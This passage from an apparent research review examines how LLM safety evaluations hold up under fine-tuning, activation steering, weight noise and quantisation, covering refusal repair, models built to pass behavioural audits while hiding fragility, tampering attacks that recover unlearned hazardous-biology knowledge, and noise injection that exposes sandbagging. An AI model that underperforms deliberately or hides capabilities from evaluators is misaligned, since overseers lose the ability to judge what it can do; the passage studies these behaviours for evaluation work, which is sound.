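The results ranged from an almost complete repair of the Gemma finance model to very little change in the Llama one. On financial requests, the Llama finance model improved by two out of 142, and two other attacks worked just as often as before. Chhabra and colleagues adjusted the strength and extent of the repair for each model, so a developer who used fixed settings might get worse results.

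The "restoring" claimed in the paper's title is hard to verify because the main results compare each fine-tuned model before and after repair but don't include the original chat model. All three Llama models already refused every plain request, so the repair had no refusals to restore on that test. The repair may simply make any model refuse more, as Han and Takahashi's patch seemed to do.

Over-refusal rose by at most 1.3 points on 1,000 ordinary instructions, but harmless requests that sound dangerous would be more likely to reveal a model that had become too cautious.

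Chhabra and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had weakened the medical Llama model's signal along the refusal direction by about a quarter at layer 13, and that nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers. In Guo and colleagues' routing explanation, the fault is instead near the output, where recognition should turn into refusal. The two teams studied different models and training data, so both could be right.

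A surviving signal and an easy repair suggest, but do not establish, that fine-tuning weakened the safety training instead of erasing it. When Kissane and colleagues added the refusal direction to base models, which had never had chat safety training, the models refused over 88% of harmful requests, about as many as the chat models did. This kind of repair can therefore work even if no safety training is left to recover. A fairer test would apply the same repair to the damaged model and to its base model. If the damaged model needed a much smaller intervention, that would be evidence that some safety training had survived.

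Even good evidence that the signal survives would matter mainly to a developer deciding how to fix the model. Before its repair, the Gemma finance model fulfilled 72% of harmful financial requests, and users would have received those answers however strong the signal was. A buyer should judge a copy by how it behaves as supplied, because most people who download one will never repair it.

### Models built to pass the test

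The opposite problem is a model that behaves well until its internal activations are disturbed. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, use the term "audit gap" for the difference between how safe a model appears in ordinary tests and how safe it appears when it is disturbed directly. To show that such a gap can exist, they altered three small chat models so that each still refused harmful requests in normal use but complied when they made a small, specific change to its activations.

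Tests that only observed the models did not expose the fragility. On plain harmful requests, the altered models were at least as safe as the originals. The altered Llama was easier to jailbreak than its original, but the altered Gemma was harder. The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell the original model's refusals from compliant replies. The probe worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered models, so even this internal measurement did not expose the fragility while the model was undisturbed.

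Jiang and colleagues then disturbed the models in two ways. First, they changed the weights by training the models on harmful examples and recorded how quickly compliance reached 80%. Second, they left the weights unchanged and pushed the activations at one middle layer in whatever direction made compliance most likely, up to a limit. As a control, they applied random pushes within the same limit. Each cell of the table gives the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

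| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests fulfilled | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled after a targeted push | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Training steps needed to reach 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random pushes never raised the rate above 12%, so the altered models were not simply sensitive to any disturbance. A measure based on random changes, such as the VISAGE score, could therefore miss their weakness.

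The control also limits what the audit gap implies about compression, because compression errors are usually more like a random change than a targeted one. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their altered models stayed safe when quantised. Their fine-tuning result is narrow because they trained on harmful examples, whereas most people fine-tune on harmless ones.

To measure how much safety a model loses for a given push, the team proposed a Latent Vulnerability Score:

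score = drop in the harmlessness of the reply / log(1 + size of the push)

Negative drops count as zero, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. At the disturbed layer, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times higher than the originals. A model that is already harmful scores near zero because it has no safety left to lose, so a low score is reassuring only if the model also behaves well when undisturbed.

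Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They also tested five published models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one of which had already had its safety training undone. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear weakness to a targeted push. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a targeted push and 8 after a random one. Five models are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, but the results don't suggest that most published models resemble the altered ones.

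### Tampering as a cautious estimate

Disturbing a model might also help predict failures that nobody has thought to test for. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to engineers testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. They asked whether tampering (changing a model's weights or activations) could predict how well text-only attacks would work.

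Most of the experiments concern unlearning, which is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology, and studied 65 versions of the model. The original answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. The version that best balanced removing this knowledge with keeping general ability scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The most successful text attack raised that version's score only to 28%, but the most successful form of tampering raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tested it only with text would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

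In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five text attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute in 60 versions. Che and colleagues therefore call fine-tuning a conservative estimate, meaning it usually overstates how badly a model will fail when an attacker can use only text.

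Milder changes, such as removing 15% of a model's weights or fine-tuning it on ordinary Wikipedia text, also recovered knowledge, and the amount recovered correlated with how well text attacks worked. When the team predicted the worst outcome of a text attack from the results of four attacks, including tampering among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. This suggests that a model's response to ordinary damage can provide information that its baseline score does not. However, the 65 versions are not independent evidence, because they all come from one model and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs.

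The evidence for refusal is much weaker. Che and colleagues ran similar attacks on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight that refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning was again at least as successful as the best text attack on eight of the nine. But they found no clear correlation between how well a version resisted tampering and how well it resisted text attacks. With only nine versions, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

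A private attack that works over several turns of conversation gave a different result. Its success correlated with that of tampering, but tampering was often less successful, so it did not give a conservative estimate of this attack's success. A developer can therefore treat a model's failure under tampering as a warning, but can't treat its resistance to tampering as proof that no conversation will break it.

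An overly pessimistic estimate is also of limited use. Jiang and colleagues point out that enough harmful training will break any small open-weight model, so they recorded how soon each one failed. After heavy tampering, a robust model and a fragile one would have similar final scores.

### Multiplying safety by capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also follow models throughout harmful fine-tuning instead of testing them only before and after. They train each model for 500 steps, stop every 100 steps to measure it, and calculate

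tamper resistance at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

The overall score is the area under this curve and can be at most 1. Capability is average accuracy on three general tests. Safety is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, so it measures missing knowledge rather than refusal.

Multiplying safety by capability penalises a defence that makes a model safe by ruining its capability. One of the eleven models, a version of Llama-3-8B with a defence called TAR, had an average safety of 0.917 but a capability of only 0.144, and its overall score of 0.145 was the lowest. A model guessing among four answers would get 75% of the biology questions wrong, so guessing alone can't explain a safety of 0.917. The model probably often failed to give a recognisable answer, which would also explain its low capability.

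The product of safety and capability can also be the same for a safe but weak model and a capable but unsafe one. A hypothetical model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.3 scores 0.27, as does one with safety 0.45 and capability 0.6. Someone worried about weapons would prefer the first, though someone choosing an assistant might prefer the second. Adding up the scores over time loses more information, because a model that fails suddenly near the end can have the same total as one that is mediocre throughout.

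Measuring safety by wrong answers also lets a model score well simply because it never learned much biology. Qwen3-1.7B scored higher (0.334) than the larger Qwen3-4B (0.284). The smaller model may resist tampering better, or it may just know less. The overall score can't distinguish these explanations, so evaluations need to report safety and capability separately.

Small score differences in the ranking mean little. Changing the number of training examples per step moved Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.022, more than the gap between second place (0.334) and fifth (0.316). That range includes the best of the three defended models (0.321) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.316), which had no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, which adds uncertainty.

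### Noise that makes a model do better

All of these comparisons assume that the original model performed to the best of its ability. A model that is *sandbagging* deliberately performs below its ability in a test, so its baseline score is too low. An evaluator might then conclude that the model has too little knowledge of weapons to be dangerous.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage should almost never make an honest model much better at a test. In a sandbagging model, however, the damage might disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. They instructed five models with up to about 14 billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions badly, then added increasing amounts of random noise to all the weights. For comparison, they did the same to the models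 with an instruction to answer as well as possible. They calculated

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

They tested each model on three sets of questions, including one on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.07 when the models were trying to answer well and between 1.18 and 10.29 when they were underperforming. The ratio can be slightly above 1 even when a model is trying to answer well, because the calculation uses the best result from five series of tests at about 100 noise levels each.

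The largest ratios overstate how much ability the noise recovered. Phi-3-medium's accuracy on school science questions rose 10.29-fold, so it must have started below 10%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had been avoiding right answers, and scrambling its choices would alone have raised its score. The gap was much narrower for Llama-3-8B, whose ratio on the hazardous questions was 1.18 when it was underperforming and 1.07 when it wasn't.

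Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect sandbagging from the ratio. It was right in every further case they tried, including a model with 70 billion weights and one trained to hide its knowledge unless the user supplied a password. The password-protected model was the harder test, because it had been trained to underperform and not just instructed to. Its score on hazardous questions rose 2.74-fold.

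In all these cases, the researchers had caused the underperformance themselves. Noise might disrupt sandbagging less easily if a model learned it during its original training. Noise might also fail to reveal harder skills, such as programming, if it destroys them as quickly as it disrupts the sandbagging. A model whose performance doesn't improve under noise could therefore still be sandbagging.

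A damaged copy can therefore be more dangerous than the original's score suggests, even if it refuses just as often. Tice and colleagues used random noise rather than 4-bit quantisation, so they did not show that an ordinary compressed copy would reveal hidden abilities. But Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation undermined unlearning, so a developer who has suppressed dangerous knowledge should repeat both the knowledge test and the refusal test on the compressed copy.
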